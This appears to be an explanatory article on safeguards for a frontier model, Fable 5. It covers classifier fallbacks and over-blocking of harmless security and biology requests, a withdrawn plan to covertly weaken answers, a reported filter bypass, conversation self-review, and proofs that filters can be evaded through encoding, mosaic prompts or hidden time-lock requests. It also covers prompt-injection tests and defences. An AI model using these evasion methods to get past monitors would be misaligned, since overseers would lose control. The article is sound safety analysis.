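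### Falling back to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests. If a filter flagged 0.05% of requests, independently, sessions would need about 100 requests each for 5% of them to be affected. Most chats are much shorter, though sessions with a programming agent may not be, so Fable 5's filters probably flagged considerably more than 0.05% of requests.

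The average also obscures large differences between users. Someone drafting contracts might never have seen a fallback, while a biology student would have seen one almost every time. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after launch, the filter sent even the question "What is protein?" to the weaker model. Later that week, the same question got a normal answer.

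A fallback is much less annoying than a refusal, but not everyone got one. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API were refused outright unless they had turned on the fallback. Claude Code switched models automatically, but it recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so people testing the model had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

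Robotwave's *AI Waves 13* notes that the filters also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user can therefore trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may open dozens of documents that its user has never seen. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, found that Fable 5 refused anything even loosely related to security, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, complained that the filter treated a request for secure code as hacking work.

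Anthropic expected such complaints. Dianne Penn, who manages its research products, told Fortune (2026) that the filters might block some harmless requests at first, but that the company wanted to make the model available as soon as it safely could.

### The safety margin

Many of these false positives were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers' score threshold low enough that a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. This blocks some requests that Anthropic believes are probably harmless, a range it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

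A wide margin catches harmful requests that happen to look mild, and it limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose, as an illustration, that a request for attack code scores 0.8 and a disguise lowers its score to 0.5. The disguised request gets through if the filter's threshold is 0.7 but is blocked if the threshold is 0.4. At the lower threshold, the same disguise helps only with requests that originally scored below 0.7, which are less dangerous. However, every legitimate request scoring between 0.4 and 0.7 now triggers a fallback.

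In July, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity use that it trains the classifiers to tell apart. Two are "dual use", meaning the same work can serve attackers or defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding an attack from security software | Block everything |
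| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
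| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it, education | Allow everything, though some false positives will occur |

Suiche's request for secure code belongs in the last row, so the filter made a mistake by Anthropic's own rules. A penetration tester who complained about being blocked would be objecting to the rule itself, since the filter would be working as intended. More training can reduce false positives like Suiche's, but not those that the rule requires.

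The rules for dual-use work are hard to apply because they depend on facts that the text doesn't contain. Anthropic acknowledges that whether a penetration test is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. An attacker can claim to have permission, and the classifier can't check. The rule on finding flaws is even harder to apply, because it depends on whether other models would miss the flaw. That depends on how good those models are, and nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find before someone has found it. As rival models improve, more flaws should also move from the second row to the third. A classifier that has to guess at these facts will make many mistakes, and a wide margin turns most of them into false positives.

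Early tests suggest that the strictness made attacks harder. One outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful single-turn requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of them. A bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first look. Participants in the bounty programme also spent much less time than those in the public challenge of February 2025, which did produce a universal jailbreak.

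### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety, disclosed that one restriction would deliberately weaken answers to requests about building frontier language models, with no fallback and no notice to the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the passage, which lists possible methods such as altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

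Anthropic argued that building competing models with Claude already broke its terms of service, and that a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to ignore those terms. Secrecy may also have helped in a way Anthropic did not spell out, because attackers who don't know they have been flagged have no reason to rephrase their requests.

Critics protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them, including people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that the restriction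 would also hurt people who build AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

The research platform alphaXiv raised what seems to be the most important objection. A researcher who gets a poor result from a secretly weakened model can't tell whether the idea was bad, the code was wrong or the provider had interfered. The figure of 0.03% therefore understates the harm, because anyone doing AI research would have had to wonder about every disappointing answer, not just the few that were weakened.

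Anthropic backed down on the evening of 10 June, the day after launch, and said it would openly send flagged requests about building language models to Opus 4.8, as it did with other flagged requests. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### The Amazon bypass and the export controls

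Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its filters. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

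Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor. It found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own filter, but outsiders can repeat its comparison with other public models. The government had at most three days to work out whether the method would unlock anything worse.

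The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained in close cooperation with officials. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

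The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is a poor guide to how well the filter would block a new one. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, the new classifier did little for security and made the model worse for programmers. It did get the model back online. Pressure from regulators, like attacks, can lead a developer to lower a filter's threshold.

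The dispute also showed that developers and governments had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to discover. They can raise the resulting level if they think it is too low, but they can't reduce it.

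A jailbreak scores CJS-0 if it adds nothing to what existing tools can do, whatever its other features. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it. The Amazon bypass would probably also score CJS-0, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct.

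### Rewriting the biology rules

Fable 5's biology filter was even blunter than its cybersecurity filter, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the alternative as holding back the whole model for weeks or months while Anthropic worked out finer rules. Launching with the broad filter gave users in other fields earlier access but disadvantaged people with biology questions.

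Anthropic introduced the finer rules on 7 August, 59 days after launch. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses to allow, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85%. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and doctors and nurses should get more help with clinical work.

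Generating new examples from the edited rules was probably quick, but specialists took several weeks to decide where to draw the boundary for a single field.

The boundary is hard to draw because medicine often starts with something dangerous. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Someone planning a weapon can describe the work in the same terms as an honest researcher, and Anthropic expects state programmes in particular to be good at this. It also judges that Fable 5 could give such people help they couldn't find elsewhere. The case for a strict filter is therefore stronger here than in cybersecurity, where much of what the filter blocked was available from other models.

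The 85% figure measures the drop in fallbacks, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for how many harmful requests the looser classifier now misses. The remaining 15% also includes most of what professional biologists want. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In a later announcement, the company applies the 85% to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The rewrite therefore largely solved the problem for patients and students but changed little for researchers.

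### Looser rules for everyone, and more for verified users

The cybersecurity rules changed next, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 around the start of September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Code users could expect the cybersecurity filters to intervene about 60% less often per session. Part of this reduction came from the new rules, which allow Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, something the July categories had allowed only in part. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

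Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits, and searching for flaws in binaries (compiled programs without their source code) still go to a weaker model. The restriction on binaries may be a rough substitute for knowing who is asking. Someone with only the binary is more likely to be examining somebody else's software, since people who maintain a program usually have its source code. But security staff often have to check products they bought from other companies, so the restriction will affect honest users too.

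Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, gives a rough measure of how much the filters reduce an agent's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Weaker models completed the tasks on which the filters intervened, which probably explains most of the gap.

Anthropic verifies professionals through two schemes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, which give approved people and organisations access to models with looser filters in their own field. A biologist in the second scheme can ask Mythos 5.1 about drug design but still faces the restrictions on hacking. OpenAI has a similar scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI reviews applicants' biosafety and security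 controls, among other things, and also acknowledges that its standard filters cause some researchers a lot of difficulty.

Verification addresses the right problem, because dual-use requests are hard to classify without knowing who is asking. A hospital laboratory and a weapons programme may send the same question, but only the laboratory should pass a background check. Verification also lets the provider keep strict filters for the public without giving up the model's most valuable uses.

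However, verified access has been slow to reach people. At launch in June, Anthropic promised some biomedical researchers access within weeks. By the release of Fable 5.1, it had enrolled its first participants and expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. At that point, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Freelance security researchers, students and small laboratories abroad are the least likely to have an institution to vouch for them, and some do useful work. Verification also can't stop an approved employee from misusing the model, or a thief from using a stolen account, so the provider still has to monitor approved users.

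Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, keeps this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two versions, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public one. The company had recently expanded both verification programmes, which now give organisations in either field a way to get access to Mythos. Anthropic also cut the price by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

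### Reviewing conversations afterwards

A provider can use looser live filters if it has a good chance of catching misuse later. Since June 2026 Anthropic has looked for such misuse through self-assessment, in which Claude reviews its own conversations. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude records after each response whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm involved and whether it refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

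Its detection rates on Fable 5, 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations, are measured against a stronger classifier's output, so they reflect agreement between the two systems. Any kind of misuse that both overlook won't appear in the results.

*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports that the engineers first trained Claude to imitate reviews written by Mythos Preview, which had been given the full safety rules. They then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for, among other things, identifying the right kind of harm and setting a sensible priority. The review adds less than 2% to the computation required. In a comparison of four model sizes at a false-positive rate of 1%, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%.

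The engineers also tried removing all examples of certain harms, such as financial fraud, from the training data. Claude still caught more than 80% of fraud. This suggests that a capable model can recognise some kinds of misuse without training examples of each, which would reduce the work of setting rules.

Self-assessment does much worse as a live filter. When the engineers used it to block requests on the spot, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can learn from a block which wording to change. They can't do this when self-assessment runs silently. Anthropic gave up this advantage when it made its safeguard on AI research visible, but keeping self-assessment secret doesn't affect honest users' answers.

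Each night the system groups the flags by organisation and passes accounts with several serious ones to the safety team. Grouping makes the 1% false-positive rate manageable. If errors were independent, a legitimate account with 50 conversations a day would get five or more false flags on only about one day in 7,000. Real errors cluster, so a computer security teacher would be flagged far more often, but a person reviews the account before anything happens to it. Ifeng reports that the method uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from one business customer, and that Anthropic reported them to the US authorities' clearing house for such cases. In September the method also uncovered a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

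O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a prompt persuading Claude to help with something harmful may also persuade it that the conversation was fine. A separate classifier captures less of the context, but the attacker hasn't spent the whole conversation trying to persuade it. O'Shei expects organisations to use both methods, and Anthropic does.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives some indirect evidence on how well all these layers work together. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, none of them used Fable or Mythos models. This fits the view that strict filters lead criminals to use weaker models, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about nine weeks of that period, and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

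Reviewing conversations later requires storing them, and many companies had chosen Claude on condition that Anthropic stored nothing. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring all traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. It promised not to train models on the data. After customers complained, it developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for misuse while the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that a public test version opened in November. By default, the customer does any human review. That should work for a bank watching for a rogue employee, but much less well when the customer itself is misusing the model.

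## Proofs that some harmful requests cannot be filtered

UK AISI's testers have broken every system they tried. Today's filters may not be good enough yet, or it may be impossible for any filter to stop every attack. Two groups of researchers have published proofs that point to the second explanation, one using the theory of what computers can and can't calculate and the other using cryptography. The theorems are narrower than the papers' titles suggest, and how much they matter for a real filter depends on how powerful the filter is and what information it has access to.

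### Judging what a text does

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic from semantic rules. A syntactic rule, such as a ban on a list of slurs, concerns the characters in a text, and a program can easily check it. A semantic rule, such as a ban on malicious software, concerns what the text means or does. Constitutional Classifiers enforce semantic rules.

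Some semantic rules are impossible to enforce perfectly. Suppose a filter could read any program and always determine whether it would delete the user's files. For any program P that never touches files, we can write a new program that runs P and then deletes the user's files. The new program does harm only if P finishes. The filter could therefore determine whether P finishes or runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour except those that all programs have or none do.

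Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give a more exact result in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists only when some algorithm can decide which texts break the rule. Otherwise, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts.

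This result is less serious than it sounds because the count ignores how often each text occurs. Amer and colleagues also show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden text and almost never blocks a permitted one, but there may be no general method for finding that filter. If texts have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, because it could be a very long list of the forbidden texts. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't explain why any particular jailbreak works.

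Attackers don't follow a fixed pattern of use. If a share α of requests come from attackers who succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per request is at least α·σ·λ, however rarely the filter errs on ordinary traffic. With one attacker in 100,000 requests, a 50% success rate and a loss of $10 million, this minimum is $50 per request.

Glukhov and colleagues give another argument, which does hold for texts of limited length. A harmful recipe is just as harmful when encrypted if the reader has the key, and any harmless-looking text could be a harmful one written in some reversible code. If the model can apply any code the user asks for, and the filter doesn't know which codes the user can undo, the filter must permit either everything or nothing.

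Language models often make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, but an agent that can run programs makes far fewer, so the assumption suits agents better than chatbots. The result also depends on the filter reading only the answer. Users normally have to tell the model which code to use, and a filter that reads the request can see that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the result doesn't cover filters that judge the request and answer together, as an exchange classifier does.

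### Harmful wholes made of harmless parts

A filter can also fail even if it judges every text correctly, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless parts. In what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt, the attacker asks for each part in a separate conversation and combines the answers. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that each have ordinary uses.

Even if a filter permits only two answers, a long enough series of them could spell out any text, because each choice between the two conveys one bit of information. At eight bits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 answers. Collecting them by hand would be tedious, but a program could do it easily, though an input filter might detect the odd instructions.

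The main limitation is that the attacker has to know how the parts fit together. Any model will supply the letters of the alphabet, for example, but they only help someone who knows what to spell. The amateur weapon-maker whom Sharma and colleagues had in mind would probably struggle to plan a mosaic. A trained chemist would find it easier but would need the model less. In an agent, a tool may combine some of the parts, so the user needs less knowledge.

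Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. Anthropic does this kind of monitoring when it groups flagged conversations each night, but it starts from conversations that already look suspicious. A mosaic made entirely of harmless requests might never be flagged. Finding such a mosaic would require searching stored conversations for parts that add up to something harmful, which is much harder than classifying conversations one at a time.

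### A filter that cannot read what the model can

Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because a filter of the same size would be slow and expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that if the model can do more computation than the filter, an attacker may be able to write a harmful prompt that the model can interpret and the filter can't.

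The proof relies on computational indistinguishability. Two sources of text are computationally indistinguishable if no program with a given amount of computing power can tell which source a text came from noticeably better than by guessing. The sources may still differ, and a more powerful program might be able to tell them apart.

The main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that make the model misbehave, and no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the two sources. The harmful source runs about as quickly as the innocent one.

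This limits the filter's accuracy. Suppose any such filter's blocking rate can differ by at most δ between the two sources. A filter that blocks a share *q* of innocent prompts then blocks at most *q* + δ of the harmful ones. If δ is 0.01%, a filter that blocks 0.05% of innocent prompts blocks at most 0.06% of harmful ones, and a filter that blocks 95% of harmful prompts must also block about 95% of innocent ones.

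The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message. It is quick to create, but opening it takes a set number of steps that must be done one after another, so extra processors don't help. In the proof, the attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like an ordinary prompt. The model has time to open it, but the filter does not. Nobody has proved that such puzzles exist, though cryptographers have several candidates. A quantum computer could break the one that Ball and colleagues use, but a newer candidate may resist quantum attacks.

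Ball and colleagues also prove versions for stronger filters, covering every filter that runs in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and cryptographers usually treat it as the limit of what is feasible.

| What the filter reads | Filters that fail | Cryptographic assumption | What the model must be like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | It opens hidden puzzles and obeys them |
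| The prompt | All polynomial-time filters | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | It shares a secret key with the attacker |
| The prompt | All polynomial-time filters | Public-key encryption exists (anyone can encrypt, only the key's owner can decrypt) | It publishes one key and keeps the matching one secret |
| The prompt and the answer | All polynomial-time filters, even ones that run longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | It hides harm in answers that look normal |

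A related theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. It shows that if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark) can survive certain kinds of edit, a harmful instruction can survive a filter that makes only those edits.

### How far the prompt theorem reaches

The proof uses an artificial model that behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts but changes its behaviour when it finds a hidden request, so in effect it has a backdoor. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Gluch, cautions that the theorem does not show that any given deployed model is already open to jailbreaks. The theorem also gives no estimate of how hard it would be to find an attack on an honestly trained model. UK AISI's automated attack is much better evidence of that difficulty.

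Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but argue that an outside body often can't inspect the model it wants to make safe. Its filter then has to work for any model, so a single model on which it fails would defeat a guarantee. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on an external filter for a model it doesn't trust. It is weaker for a company filtering a model it trained itself, unless someone has tampered with the training. Ball and colleagues also point out that weaknesses that look artificial in theory sometimes turn up in practice, as in 2016, when a thief used one to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum, a system for automated contracts.

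The theorem applies only when the filter has far less computing power than the model. If the model can take *t* steps for each token, the filter must be limited to far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2 and *t* were a million, *t*^ε would be only a thousand. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a filter with a quarter of the model's computing power. In the later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. That conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows only that a filter with far less computing power than the model can fail.

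Some practical evidence suggests that a smaller gap between filter and model can also let harmful requests through. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes an attack, inspired by the theorem, that disguised requests so that several commercial chatbots could interpret them but the chatbots' filters could not. Ball and colleagues also ran small experiments, but these provide little evidence about strong filters because the two open filters they used missed 34% and 79% of jailbreak prompts even without a disguise.

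*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested filters with increasing amounts of computing power. Harmful answers became rarer but levelled off above zero for every model and filter tested. This is weak evidence for a fundamental limit, because the filters relied largely on keywords and simple patterns, and more computation can't fix a poor keyword list. A keyword test also decided which answers counted as harmful. The paper's "white-box" filter used answer length and a measure of confidence instead of activations, although the term usually means access to a model's internals.

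The main theorem also doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, although Marinov and Fitzgerald note that attackers might find prompts that fool it too. Ball and colleagues doubt that such a filter makes sense, because anyone who had one could use it instead of the untrusted model. But a company can use one model for both jobs, as Anthropic does with Claude's self-assessment. That method did poorly as a live filter, so a filter isn't secure just because it is as capable as the model.

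Filters may work better with access to the model's activations. Ball and colleagues' theorems apply to filters without access to the model's internals. A model that works out a hidden request presumably represents it somewhere in its activations, where a probe might find it. The success of Anthropic's probe, which uses little compute, suggests that the information available to a filter matters as much as its size. Probes don't guarantee detection, however. Amer and colleagues treat them as evidence about particular systems, and a model built to deceive might represent the request in a form that a simple probe misses.

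### Harm that shows only later

The theorem on prompts doesn't rule out a good exchange classifier, which reads the answer as well as the prompt and seems to solve the problem. A weapons recipe is dangerous however the attacker asked for it, so a filter that recognises the recipe can block it without understanding the request.

The theorem on outputs does cover exchange classifiers, because its filter reads both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues prove that for every model there is a second model of similar speed, and a measure of harm under which the second model's answers are harmful, but no polynomial-time filter can distinguish them from the first model's harmless answers. The measure represents an answer's eventual effects in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can look up. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company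 exclude certain clients. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object to how the proof defines harm. The second model hides a secret message in its answers, and the measure of harm works by finding that message, so the two share a channel that the filter can't read. They argue that this conflicts with their own requirement that a system should behave as specified when nobody is attacking it. They don't dispute the theorem, and they think a filter may have to be about as complex as the model.

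Their objection seems strong for chemical weapons, where an expert can usually recognise a dangerous answer by reading it. It is weaker for an agent's long-term plans, whose effects may be hard to predict even for someone who reads every word.

Agents also have an advantage over chatbots in that a filter can check their actions as well as their text. Amer and colleagues prove that no filter can always predict from a program's text whether the program will take a harmful action, but that a filter that monitors the program as it runs can block every action on a forbidden list without blocking any others. This works only if the operator can list the harmful actions and the filter can detect each one in time to stop it. In the Lisbon booking, such a filter could reliably prevent the agent from emailing anyone outside the company. But if the agent needs to email the hotel, the filter has to determine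 whether the message reveals something it shouldn't, which is hard because it again depends on what the text means.

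## Filtering what an agent reads and does: tests against prompt injection

In the Lisbon booking, the manager writes a sentence or two, and the agent reads pages of text by hotels, reviewers and advertisers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, sort an agent's inputs by how far the agent should trust them. They count the developer's standing instructions and the user's request as trusted, and anything a tool returns as untrusted, because the operator doesn't control what outsiders write. Stored documents and training data fall in between, because most designers trust them but attackers can sometimes poison them.

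Developers put markers between these inputs in the text the model reads, but nothing forces the model to treat what follows a marker as information only. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes prompt injection to this lack of a formal way to tell instructions from data. A filter has to make the distinction instead. This differs from catching jailbreaks because a planted instruction may be to do something ordinary, such as reserve a hotel room, which is harmful only because the user never asked for it. The filter therefore usually has to know what the user did ask for.

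### The AgentDojo tests

AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection in four simulated workplaces: an office suite with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 tasks for users, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and 27 goals for attackers, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Most of the models in the original study are obsolete, but researchers still use the tests to compare filters.

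Each test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. The attacker's instruction is somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as an incoming email, and the agent comes across it while doing the task. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900.

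AgentDojo measures how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how many attacks achieve their goal. A filter that blocked everything would bring attack success to zero, but the agent would score badly on the other two measures because it could no longer do its tasks. A simple program scores the agent by checking, for example, whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

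In the original tests, more capable models were often easier to attack, because weaker ones tended to fail at the attacker's task even when they accepted it. Results also depended on the setting. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in Slack, where outsiders control much of what the agent reads. In the travel agency, attacks that aimed to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details never succeeded.

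An early filter used a small trained classifier that stopped the agent whenever it detected an injection. It caught many attacks but also halted a lot of legitimate work. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, found that it flagged 28% of clean tool results, so an agent that had to read many such results would seldom finish its task.

Another early defence, the tool filter, restricts the agent's tools instead of inspecting text. The agent chooses its tools before it reads anything from outside, so an agent that only has to summarise emails can't send them. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. However, in 17% of the tests, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that pays bills has to be able to send money. The method also fails when the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read something from outside.

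### Removing the planted text

PromptArmor, the filter that Shi and colleagues propose, is an ordinary language model with a carefully written prompt and no special training. After each tool call, it checks the result for instructions that don't belong there. If it finds one, it quotes the instruction, and a simple program deletes the quoted words. Models often change spaces or punctuation when they quote, so the program matches the words and ignores whatever lies between them. The agent then continues the user's task with the remaining text.

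With GPT-4.1 as the agent and no filter, at least one of four standard attacks succeeded in 54.5% of cases. When GPT-4.1 also served as the filter, no attack succeeded. The filter flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. GPT-4.1 was better at spotting planted instructions as a filter than at resisting them as an agent, probably because the filter had only one question to answer and no task to finish. A filter from the same family as the agent can therefore work well, at least against attacks this simple.

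The filter model can't be very small. Shi and colleagues tried three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of clean results. When it reasoned first, it missed 76% of contaminated results instead. The 32-billion-parameter version did about as well as GPT-4.1. The model's knowledge also matters. GPT-3.5, an older model, hadn't learned what "prompt injection" meant and missed 60% of contaminated results. Adding a definition to its prompt cut that to 16% but raised false positives from 0.06% to 11%.

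In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested two filters that sit between the agent and its tools. The Sanitizer is a language model that reads the user's request and each tool result, then rewrites the result without any suspicious instructions. The Minimizer removes from the agent's requests any private details that the tool doesn't need. In the Lisbon task, it might let the agent send a hotel the number of guests but not their home addresses.

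The Sanitizer alone cut attack success on GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero. The Minimizer cut it only to 18%, because it helps mainly when the attacker wants to steal data. Using both was worse than using the Sanitizer alone, because the Minimizer often removed details the tools needed.

Without an attack, the Sanitizer reduced the share of completed tasks from 83% to 74%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that got worse in at least two of three runs. They blame the filter for two, where it removed necessary information, and attribute the other seven to mistakes by the agent. The filter may have contributed to those seven too. If an agent repeatedly fails a task only when the filter is on, the rewritten text may be harder to use even though the information is still there.

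Rewriting also takes computation. The Sanitizer used 2.67 times as many output tokens as the unprotected agent, because it has to copy out every tool result. Its reported input tokens were about half the agent's, but that figure probably covers only what the filter itself reads. In the bank and Slack settings, the tests took 3,348 seconds with this defence and 8,417 with CaMeL, a stricter system that turns the user's request into a program and controls which data can reach each step.

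Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in the tests. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text overwrote the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so even an agent that ignored the attack would fail. Other tasks counted as failures if the agent sent an extra message. Fixing such faults raised the unprotected agent's success under one attack from 61% to 72%. Another set of tests, Agent Security Bench, forced the attacker's tools on the agent. When the agent could choose its own tools, attack success fell from 74% to 9%.

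Such filters do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. PromptArmor withstood the automated attacks its designers tried, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues later got past it in about three-quarters of their Slack tests and past the Sanitizer in about 30%.

### AgentArmor: tracing where an action came from

A filter can also check what led the agent to act, rather than how suspicious a text looks. AgentArmor, developed at ByteDance (Wang, Liu and colleagues, *AGENTARMOR*, 2025), treats the record of an agent's steps like a computer program and checks how information flows through it.

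AgentArmor starts by turning the record into a graph. The user's request, each tool result, each tool and each detail passed to a tool become points, and lines connect each point to whatever influenced it. The record doesn't show what influenced a decision, so AgentArmor uses a language model to infer which earlier texts led to each proposed action.

A registry then adds facts that the record leaves out. For example, a command to copy a software project also creates a folder on the user's computer. The registry also gives data and tools two security labels, each low, medium or high. Confidentiality, *C*, is how secret something is, and integrity, *I*, is how far the system can trust it.

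The last step works out the missing labels and checks them. If a point *v* depends on several sources *u*, it gets the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them:

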